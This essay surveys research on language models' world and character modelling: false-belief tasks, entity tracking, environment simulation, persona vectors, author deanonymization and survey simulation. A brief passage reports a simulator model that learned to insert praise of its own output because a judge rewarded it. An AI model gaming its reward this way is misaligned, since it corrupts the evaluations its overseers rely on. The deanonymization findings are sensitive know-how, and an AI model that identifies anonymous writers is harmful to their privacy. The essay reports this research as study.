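Psychologists call this kind of scene a false-belief task, and have long used it to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 such passages to 41 models whose parameters anyone can download. The first character was present when someone else moved the object in half the passages, and away in the other half. Every passage named both places twice, and the researchers balanced which place came first and last, so a model that always chose the place mentioned last would have scored 50 per cent.

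They compared the probabilities that each model gave the two places as the next word. Fourteen of the 41 models reliably shifted towards the right place when the character's knowledge changed. Accuracy averaged 56.4 per cent across all the models and reached 74.5 per cent for the best, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. The base version of OLMo 2 13B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, was among the best, so this much success doesn't require post-training. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. All the models were small by the standards of 2026, so the gap between them and people is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

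The developers of OLMo 2 and Pythia also released copies of their models saved at many points during pre-training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used these copies in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* to see when the ability appeared. The Pythia models, which were trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the OLMo models, stayed at chance whatever their size. The OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved late in pre-training. A smaller OLMo model did not improve despite being trained on a great deal of text, so the ability seems to need both a large network and a lot of data.

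Rivière and her co-authors also tested whether the models tracked the basic facts of each scene, using prompts such as "The person who moved the shovel to the van was". The models generally learned to complete these prompts earlier than the sentences about beliefs, and completed them more accurately. That order makes sense if predicting a character's mistake first requires a record of the scene.

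The record was not fully coherent, however. The character who moves the object always knows where it is, but when the last sentence was about that character's knowledge, OLMo 2 13B gave more probability to the old location if the other character had missed the move. The model had apparently represented that someone in the story was mistaken without firmly linking the mistake to the right person.

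Wording also had a large effect. At the end of the main phase of pre-training, the two larger OLMo models beat chance on false-belief passages only when the final sentence described where the character "thinks" the object is. When it described where the character "looks", they tended to choose the object's real location. The word "thinks" also made them more likely to choose the old location when the character had watched the object being moved. Trott and colleagues found a bias of similar strength in people. Writers may tend to use "thinks" when the thought is likely to be wrong, which would make the word a useful clue. A decent overall score can therefore come partly from tracking who saw what and partly from responding to the word "thinks".

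### How a model connects people, objects and facts

To predict what Nadia will do, a model has to connect her, the scissors and the drawer, and keep that connection separate from the one between Emil, the scissors and the toolbox. Prakash and colleagues traced how a post-trained Llama model with 70 billion parameters does this in short stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does.

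In its middle layers, the model marks each character, object and drink by its order in the story, so Carla is the second character and the cup is the second object. The token "coffee" receives copies of the markers for Carla and the cup. When the prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains, the same two markers also reach the end of the prompt, and attention matches them with the copies at "coffee". This match retrieves a third marker, meaning "the second drink". In later layers, the model uses that marker to find the drink itself and outputs "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

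Their best evidence comes from mixing the activations of two stories. The companion story reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, so that its correct answer was the first drink, tea. The researchers copied the activations at the end of that story's prompt into the same position in the original. Copying activations from after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so the network had already retrieved the word by then. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer for both. At that stage the activations must have held something like "the first drink" rather than the name of a drink. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

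When the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the network makes another marker for that sentence. Later tokens use this marker to bring what Carla knows into the answer about Bob. The researchers are less certain what information these tokens get through the marker, but it seems to include Carla's position in the order of characters.

Llama answered 95 per cent of questions correctly when the characters could not see each other and 92 per cent when the story stated who could see whom. The post-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba, scored 96 and 91 per cent, and its base version scored 87 and 43. The base version's lower scores may be partly due to the prompt, which contained six numbered instructions, including one to answer "unknown" when a character had no belief. The scores therefore don't isolate what pre-training teaches about beliefs. The tracing experiments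 used only very simple stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, so they explain only how it succeeds.

### Keeping up with changes

In those stories each container is filled once and nothing moves afterwards. In a harder test, a model reads a description of what seven boxes contain, followed by up to 12 changes, and must say what the boxes now contain. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out that a model can answer for an unchanged box by copying the original description, so the test is informative only for boxes whose contents have changed. The paper also found that training on program code helps, which is plausible because programs constantly assign new values to existing variables.

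In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found no sign that CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model trained on code, updates a list of the boxes as it reads, the way the Othello network updates its board. They placed linear probes at the last token before the answer. Probes for the location of every object mentioned in the text were right less than 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. Probes for whether an object was in the particular box that the prompt asked about were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The network seemed to collect the relevant facts only after the prompt had specified a box. It combined the described changes in parallel rather than working through them in order from layer to layer.

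One reason may be that the text names every object someone moves, so the network can refer back to it later. An Othello move doesn't mention the discs it flips, so the network almost has to calculate them. The probes may have tested for the wrong variables, as the first linear probes did in Othello. But if Tang and colleagues are right, a model reading the scissors story may not work out where Nadia thinks the scissors are until the text makes that relevant.

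Collecting facts at the end can go wrong when something has left a box. Tang and colleagues found that the network attaches a tag to a removed object, and that this tag makes the object less likely as an answer for *any* box. In the standard test each object appears only once, so striking it out everywhere always gives the right result. The researchers wrote new cases in which it would not:

| Case | Correct result | Wrongly omitted by CodeLlama-13B | Wrongly omitted by Llama 3.1 70B |
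|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | The hat stays in its own box | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes one | The other pill stays | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and then puts it in another box | The peach is in the new box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag restored the missing object in 66 per cent of CodeLlama's failures with the hat and 73 per cent of those with the pill. It restored the peach in only 24 per cent of failures, probably because the network also had to work out which event came last. The larger model lost fewer objects in all three cases and almost never lost the peach.

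### Models that play the environment

A model can also stand in for the world in which someone else acts. A person or another program types an action, such as "open the fridge", and the model describes what happens. Researchers call this next-state prediction. If S₀ is the starting description, Aᵢ is the action at step i and Sᵢ is the result, the model estimates

P(Sₙ | S₀, A₁, S₁, …, Aₙ₋₁, Sₙ₋₁, Aₙ).

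The result is text, so this is ordinary next-token prediction on a record of an interaction, with the loss computed only on what the environment returned.

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five text environments: a simulated household (ALFWorld), school science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). In most of them, the model also had to predict whether the action completed the task. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real result exactly.

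Chat models did moderately well with no training for the task. With three examples in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted 77 per cent of results in the household, 73 per cent in the science experiments, 49 per cent in the adventures and 57 per cent in the shop. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on tens of thousands of recorded sessions from each environment. It reached 99.9, 98.6, 70.6 and 79.1 per cent in the same four environments. On the software tools, it matched 49 per cent of results exactly, while every prompted model scored zero. Its wording overlapped with the real output far more often. Some of the improvement must have come from learning each environment's exact phrasing, since the scoring gave no credit for a correct result in different words.

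In new household layouts and unfamiliar types of room, agents succeeded about as often in the fine-tuned model's version as in the real environment, so the model had done more than memorise the recorded sessions. In rule-bound environments, its accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 sessions, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters could learn the main rules. Accuracy kept improving up to about 70,000 sessions for the shop and was still improving at 160,000 for the software tools.

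Alibaba's Qwen team attempted a much broader version in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). Its models simulate seven domains: software tools, web search, a command-line terminal, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. Screens appear as structured text rather than images. The team collected more than 10 million records of interactions and trained the models first with more next-token prediction, then on example reasoning about what an action will do, and finally with reinforcement learning.

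To test them, the team took 2,170 moments from sessions in which leading AI agents had used real systems. Another language model compared each prediction with the real system's output and scored it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. It didn't require details that no simulator could know, such as the exact time. On a scale of 0 to 100, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.7, compared with 54.7 for the Qwen model it was built on. The extra training therefore made a clear difference, but it gave the model only a slight lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a strong general model that scored 58.3 without that training.

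Some correct predictions required several steps of reasoning about the state of a machine. In one case, an agent requested data from a local server and passed the reply to a formatting program. To predict that the formatter would stop with a particular error message, the model had to infer that the software for running the server was missing, so the server had never started and the request had silently returned nothing. Reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone also improved the simulation of search engines and software projects, which suggests that some of what a model learns about one environment applies to others.

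Neither study measures what text prediction alone provides. The best results came from models trained further on records of interactions, and the prompted models in Li and colleagues' comparison were chat models that had also been post-trained. Reinforcement learning can also make predictions less accurate. The Qwen team found that its model added praise for its own output to the simulated results because the judge rewarded such praise, and the team had to change the scoring to prevent this.

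### Drift in long scenarios

Li and colleagues measured how much errors build up over a rollout by letting agents act in the model's version of an environment and then replaying the same actions in the real one. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' normal success rate, so a ratio of 1 would mean the replayed actions succeeded as often as the agents normally did. With the fine-tuned Qwen model, the average ratio was 0.96 for the household, 0.91 for the science experiments, 0.92 for the adventures and 0.67 for the shop.

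The figure for the shop is low, but it is higher than the accuracy of single steps might suggest. If 79 per cent of results were right, only about 10 per cent of ten-step sessions would be free of errors, so many of the errors evidently did not affect whether the agent's actions would work. The damaging ones came mainly from search results, because the real shop has a particular stock of products and the model had to invent one. When Li and colleagues supplied the real search results at the start, the ratio for one agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

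Drift was worse when the agent did things the training records didn't cover. Those records came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and sessions with the weaker GPT-4o-mini often transferred badly. In the science environment, a version trained only on GPT-4o's sessions had a ratio of 0.49 with the weaker agent. Training on the same number of sessions from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. ALVINN had a similar problem with the edge of the road, but here the missing examples are of how the environment responds to a weaker agent's mistakes.

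The remedy can be similar too. *WorldTUI* (Edwardsson, 2026) describes a model with only 360 million parameters that imitates a computer terminal by predicting how the screen changes after each key press. It can create files, run a text editor and usually recall what the user wrote a few commands earlier, although no files exist behind the screen. At first, a mistake in one filename would spread through the rest of a session. Edwardsson adapted DAgger, letting the model make mistakes and then training it to repair the screen at the next key press. Together with some extra data, this raised the model's score on his test from 24 to 38 out of 47.

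Long stories written by models have the same weakness, but there is usually no real environment to compare them with. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduces a test in which models write long narratives and another language model finds and classifies the contradictions. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that strong models still drift into inconsistency, but that some of them made fewer errors relative to length in stories four times as long, even though longer stories have more facts to respect. This doesn't show that the longer stories were easier to keep consistent, because a story with a lower error rate can still contain more errors in total. If one story has two contradictions and another four times as long has four, the longer story has half the rate but twice as many contradictions.

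### Familiar stories and missing details

Some failures happen because a new situation looks like an old one. If the desk drawer in the scissors story were made of clear plastic, Nadia could see that it was empty and would have no reason to open it. A model that relied on the resemblance to a standard false-belief task might still predict that she would look there. A model trained on many copies of the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage might have the farmer make several trips even if the boat can hold everything. Pre-training encourages this to some degree, because most texts that open like a famous puzzle continue like one.

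Trott and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Tomer Ullman that language models failed false-belief tasks after trivial alterations. Those models are several generations old, and the newest ones may handle alterations that the older ones did not. The measured effect of "thinks" on OLMo 2 is similar, since the verb suggested that a character was mistaken even when the rest of the passage ruled that out.

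Other failures come from what the text leaves out. A description of a room rarely includes the contents of a closed drawer, which determine what happens when someone opens it. A good predictor of such a text spreads its probability over many possible contents. Sampling a token picks one of them, and the rest of the rollout has to be consistent with that choice. This is harmless in fiction, where any plausible contents will do, but in a simulation of a particular house, most of the plausible contents are wrong. Li and colleagues therefore gave their models a full description of the household at the start, including things the agent could not see.

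The Qwen team's experiments with *Qwen-AgentWorld* show how much this information matters. The team used it to simulate software tools for an agent to practise with. When the simulator received too little information about the tools' hidden state, practice lowered the agent's score on a test with real software from 32.4 to 31.5. When the team supplied that state and told the simulator how to respond, including which errors to introduce, the score rose to 36.1. The team also built invented worlds, each with a database of several hundred consistent facts, and had an agent practise web searches inside them. Its score on real searches rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while practice with a live search engine produced 45.6. These results show that a simulation can be useful without matching any real place, provided that it has a definite set of facts to stay consistent with. They don't show that an invented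 web is generally better than a real one, because the team made the simulated pages withhold full answers, which forced the agent to read further.

Edwardsson faced the same limit with his terminal, so he trained the model to correct a filename only if the name had already appeared on a real screen or in the user's typing. When the model listed a file it had never been shown, it could not have learned the right name from the text, and training it to produce one would have rewarded guessing.

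## How does a model represent the people in and behind a text?

A model predicts text better if it can tell who is writing and keep track of the characters. For example, the words "After the operation you should" continue differently in a hospital leaflet than in a patient's forum post.

### Adding up the possible authors

An ideal predictor that is unsure who wrote a text gives the next token the probability

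P(token | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) × P(token | text, a),

where the sum runs over every possible author a. The first factor is the probability that a wrote the text so far, and the second is the probability that a would continue with this token. An "author" here can be a named individual or just a kind of person.

Suppose a model reading a post about a medicine assigns a 30 per cent probability that a doctor wrote it and 70 per cent that a layperson did. The post then uses the phrase "contraindicated in renal impairment", which a doctor is eight times as likely to write at that point. The doctor's weight becomes 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and the layperson's stays at 0.7, so the probability of a doctor rises to 2.4/3.1, or about 77 per cent. If a doctor would write "mg" next half the time and a layperson a tenth of the time, the phrase raises the probability of "mg" from 22 to 41 per cent. A second phrase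 that a doctor is eight times as likely to write would raise the probability of a doctor to 96 per cent.

This is the same kind of update as in the ship's log, except that the author usually stays the same for the whole document. A real network doesn't have to keep a list of authors or calculate the sum in this form, but its loss falls as its predictions get closer to the sum's result.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model trained only on text sometimes infers a rough, partial version of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote a text, and that this inferred state affects what the model writes.

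Andreas illustrated the claim with an invented encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article contains ten statements by a single, unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles and had it write new ones. The new articles contradicted one another, but 31 per cent were consistent with a type A author and 33 per cent with a type B author. Only a type O author could have written the rest.

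A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy, which may be close to the best possible result. If the two sets of beliefs are equally large and separate, an O author's first five statements all come from the same set one time in 16, when no reader could recognise the author. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A articles, it produced text like an A author's 89 per cent of the time.

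He also described a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. The activation of a single unit predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

### Authors and characters

Fiction has an author and characters, who can know and want different things. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example completed by the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a vice-president job, unaware that he has been pursuing the same job for months. David gives her a lukewarm reference. As in the scissors story, a model has to keep track of what each character knows. It also has to represent the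 author, who has told the reader something Linda doesn't know.

Marks and colleagues credit Andreas and others with the idea that prediction requires such models of people. Their own post is mainly about the further claim that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant.

Evidence about a character is not always evidence about the author. A surgeon in a novel may use the right technical terms because the novelist looked them up. Mistakes are also ambiguous. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, and someone may correct the mistake a page later. Or the author may believe it, and the story will carry on as if it were true. When a model writes the story, the character may also be wrong because the network hasn't learned the fact, so a character's errors don't show what the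 network represents about that character.

### Personal details

Language models can often infer personal details that a text doesn't state. *SPARC* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Staab and colleagues showed this for eight attributes on 520 real Reddit profiles, without the models relying on memorised text. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) removed everything users had explicitly disclosed about themselves from their chat histories, then gave the histories to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It compared the model's guesses with those of a conventional machine-learning program and with always guessing the most common group. The scores are F₁, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both wrong guesses and missed cases.

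| Attribute | Llama | Conventional program | Commonest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Other text reveals much less. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), models guessed social media users' demographics from their posts. They identified gender correctly 69 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent if they had always guessed the most common gender. Claude identified race correctly 79 per cent of the time, the same as if it had always answered "white". One reason may be that the models had less text to work from. In the chat study, the model needed, on average, more than half of a person's history to identify their age.

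These inferences rest partly on stereotypes. Formal writing is more common among older people, so a model that associates the two will have a lower average loss but will misjudge the age of a teenager who writes formally. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on answers written in a style unusual for the writer's age, and the models misjudged it.

A network's internal state also contains information about a text's author. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) used a small sample of the numbers that a Qwen model carried forward as it read comments by 300 authors. From those numbers alone, a program estimated each author's age with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median. It also predicted sex, relationship status and education better than always guessing the most common answer. The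 comments were written by language models playing characters, who may show their age more plainly than real people do. As with any probe, the result doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### Naming the author

If the possible authors in the sum include specific people, a good enough predictor could name them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues reported how often current models can do this in *Frontier models need only one text* (December 2026). They gave each model a single text, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it.

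Their largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5 per cent. Fable also identified the username behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments. Its accuracy was 69 per cent for people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, and 2 per cent for people with none.

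A model's rating of its familiarity with a person predicted whether it would recognise their writing. Fable identified 76 per cent of reviews by the reviewers it rated most familiar and none by those it rated completely unfamiliar. This fits the idea that a model predicts text by summing over possible authors, because a model that has learned nothing about how someone writes cannot give that person extra weight.

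Models identify authors partly from the subject matter. Desai and colleagues gave Opus only five keywords about each of 34 new research papers and asked it to name two people working on the problem. One of the two was an author of the paper 12 per cent of the time. This rose to 53 per cent when Opus had the title and abstract. When it read the main text and named the author, it was right 76 per cent of the time. On public peer reviews, Fable identified the reviewer 80 per cent of the time when reviewers cited their own work and 17 per cent of the time when they did not.

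The same knowledge can help a model write like someone. Opus wrote two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 accounts, given only the username and the forum, and then tried to identify which account each comment imitated. It recognised at least one imitation for 45 per cent of the accounts that it rated as familiar and had identified from real comments. It recognised no imitations of the accounts that it rated as unfamiliar and had failed to identify from real comments. Because Opus judged its own work, the test doesn't show that a human reader would see the resemblance.

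All these models have had post-training, and most can reason at length before they answer. For Reddit accounts only slightly familiar to Fable, its accuracy rose from 8 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 38 per cent at the highest. A network in pre-training can't reason at length before it predicts the next token, so it may be worse at identifying obscure authors.

In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from her writing. It named her from 125 words of an unpublished column and from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It could not name her friends who had published little, but it sometimes named other members of their online group, perhaps because friends pick up each other's writing habits. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult*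 (2026) reported that another journalist, Tom Chivers, got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book. That is a weaker test because the book may have been in the training data.

Piper thought the models' explanations were often nonsense. Desai and colleagues used a model with web search to check 5,414 factual claims in such explanations, and it found support for 96 per cent. Both can be right, because a true statement about a reviewer's research may not be the reason the model named that reviewer.

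A model can also identify a person more easily by searching the web than by recalling what it learned in training. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents edited descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and let them search the web. The agents correctly identified 67 per cent of the users, and 90 per cent of the names they gave were right. This kind of identification depends more on extracting clues and searching than on what a network has stored about the person.

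### Directions for character traits

Researchers can test whether a network uses its representation of a person's character by editing that representation, as they did with the Othello board. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a chat model's activations that control traits such as malice or sycophancy (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong). In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues adapted the method to base models.

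To find the direction for malice, they described a character called Alex as either malicious or harmless and had the model continue a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. A second model scored the results, and the researchers kept only coherent text that showed the intended character. They averaged the activations for each version and subtracted:

persona vector = average with the trait − average without it.

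They then tested the vector by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations in one layer while the model continued new, neutral prompts. If steering makes the characters in the new text more malicious, the vector affects the output.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used saved copies of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to see when four such vectors appeared. The earliest worked after about 0.22 per cent of pre-training. The vector for malice reached full strength early, while the one for humour had barely appeared by the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, but vectors from early in pre-training could still steer the finished chat model. Next-token training had therefore produced usable representations of character long before anyone trained the model to be an assistant.

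These vectors are imperfect controls for individual traits. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that steering towards a trait and away from it had unequal effects, so altruism and its opposite may not lie on a single axis. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that some traits interfere with each other and that the usual method can't extract others. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that asking a model to adopt a persona changes its activations differently from steering it towards that persona. A vector that makes a model write maliciously may therefore not be what the model uses when it reads about a malicious person.

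### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters rather than single traits. They had three chat models play 275 roles, including consultant, teenager, ghost and swarm. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

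The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The chat models' ordinary character, the Assistant, was close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as the average activations of the ordinary Assistant minus the average across all the roles.

Steering along this axis changed how fully a model adopted a role. When asked to act as a debugger and give its name, Qwen 3 32B normally identified itself as Qwen. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical language.

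Two experiments indicate that the axis draws on distinctions present before post-training. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B read the chat version's answers, its activations separated the roles along nearly the same directions as the chat version's. Lu and colleagues also used the axis from two chat models to steer the corresponding base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the completions describe more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. So the direction already represented helpful people in the base models, but these results don't show that the base models represented an AI assistant as such.

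A model's position on the axis can also shift during a conversation. Models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, but moved away in simulated therapy sessions and in philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted the position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77). Models further from the Assistant end were moderately more likely to give harmful answers. The role also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant end. Preventing the activations from moving below a typical Assistant value cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

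A model's representation of its user can also affect what it says. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told Claude that its user was a well-known figure in AI. Claude then reported, on average, 1.4 percentage points less confidence that it would do what it had just said it would.

### Simulated survey respondents

If a model has learned how different people write, it might also predict how they would answer a survey. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) traces this idea to Argyle and colleagues, who called it silicon sampling. They gave GPT-3 short demographic backstories and found that its answers could reproduce the distribution of opinions in an American election survey.

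*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures the accuracy of such simulations by the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally good estimate. On older surveys, small open models were worth six to eight people, GPT-6 Astra was worth 21 and Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, a sample of 23 has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a sample of 1,000. The ranking of the models was almost the same on 250 polls conducted after their training data ended, so memorised results don't explain it. On surveys such as Afrobarometer, which cover populations with less presence online, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 people.

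Simulated people also vary too little. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey and found less spread on every question. On average, the simulated answers had about 24 per cent of the real standard deviation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that a chat model may be able to state the distribution of a group's opinions while its separate answers don't follow that distribution. If 60 per cent of a group would say yes, a model that can state this figure but always gives the likelier answer will produce a sample in which everyone says yes. Favouring the likeliest option, which made the chess models stronger, therefore makes a simulated public too uniform.

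Critics also say that simulations turn groups into stereotypes. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) cites studies in which models flattened or caricatured identity groups. Yet some of the group differences that models predict are real. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its model got the direction of differences between groups right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. But a caricature can also get the direction right. If 55 per cent of older people and 45 per cent of younger people support a policy, a prediction of 90 and 10 per cent gets the direction right but badly misrepresents both groups.

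Training on surveys can also fail to carry over to new questions. The European model was as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5 on the kinds of survey it had been trained on, but on new questions it put 4.7 per cent of answers in the wrong category, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus.

### Copies of individuals

Predicting a particular person is harder than predicting a group. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) built simulations of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. Because people don't always repeat their own answers, the researchers divided each simulation's accuracy by the person's consistency over two weeks. If someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers and the simulation matches 66 per cent, the score is about 0.83. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the simulations averaged 0.83 on the General Social Survey,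 an American opinion survey, and 0.66 on economic games. Simulations given only demographic information scored 0.74 on the survey, so the interviews added only 0.09.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion. Its simulated individuals were only slightly more accurate than the same language model without personal information, and their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real people's. Accuracy and correlation can differ widely. If 80 per cent of people say yes to a question, a simulation that always says yes is right 80 per cent of the time but never identifies who will say no.

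### Centaur and human choices

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. They computed the loss only on the participants' responses, so this is behaviour cloning with the participants as demonstrators.

The researchers tested the models on a tenth of the participants, whom they had held back from training, and on experiments that differed from the training data. The table converts the models' average losses into the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person made.

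| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A familiar kind of gambling task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | not tested |

Even before training on the experiments, Llama predicted new participants' behaviour almost as well as the specialised models. Centaur did better still, and in rollouts of one task it reproduced a range of human strategies rather than an average one, which simulated survey respondents rarely do. The result for logical reasoning is weaker than the improvement over Llama suggests. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers, so if the experiment did too, giving every answer the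 same probability would have scored 20 per cent.

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) replies that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". It objects that predicting a choice doesn't explain how the person made it. For example, one person might choose between two bets by calculating their average payoffs, and another might always choose the larger prize. Both would prefer a 50 per cent chance of £10 to a 50 per cent chance of £4, but they would disagree if the chance of £10 fell to 10 per cent. A model could accurately predict both people's choices on bets like the first without using either method.

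Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur was less certain about choices that took people longer, and that its activations predicted brain scans better than Llama's did. But any good predictor should be less certain about hard choices, and the brain comparison, like a probe, shows that the model and the brain share information, not that they process it the same way. Predicting a person's choices therefore does not by itself show that a model thinks as the person does. Stronger evidence would come from disrupting an internal step that the model supposedly shares with people, and checking whether its choices change as people's do when the same step is disrupted.

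## What does post-training change?

In supervised fine-tuning, one part of post-training, the model still learns by predicting text. In another part, people compare replies, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Post-training departs furthest from prediction when developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, and reward it for getting them right. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use abilities it already had.

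### Rewarding success instead of resemblance

Suppose the task is a mathematics problem whose answer is 72. The model writes, say, eight attempts, drawing each token at random from its own probabilities. A program called a verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is 72 and 0 otherwise, without checking the working. If two attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. The updated model writes the next set of attempts. This version of the method is called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), and most of the studies below used it.

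Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the goal as maximising J = E[r], where r is the reward and E[r] is its average over problems and the model's own attempts. The formula doesn't compare those attempts with human text, so a correct solution earns 1 even if it is unlike anything a person has written, and a fluent, expert-sounding solution with the wrong answer earns 0. The first premise of the human-ceiling inference, that training rewards agreement with what people wrote, therefore doesn't apply. The model also practises on text it wrote itself, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes, which ALVINN did not learn from a recording of a good driver.

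Reinforcement learning can surpass human performance without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves, and became better than any person. This approach isn't yet practical for language, because a network that writes random tokens would almost never solve a problem. Even a pre-trained model may succeed too rarely to learn. If it solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is 57 per cent when p is 0.1 but only 0.8 per cent when p is 0.001. When all eight fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning therefore provide no training signal.

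### One attempt against hundreds

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines the two sides of the dispute. Elicitation raises the probability of behaviour the model could already reach, while creation enlarges the set of behaviours it can reach.

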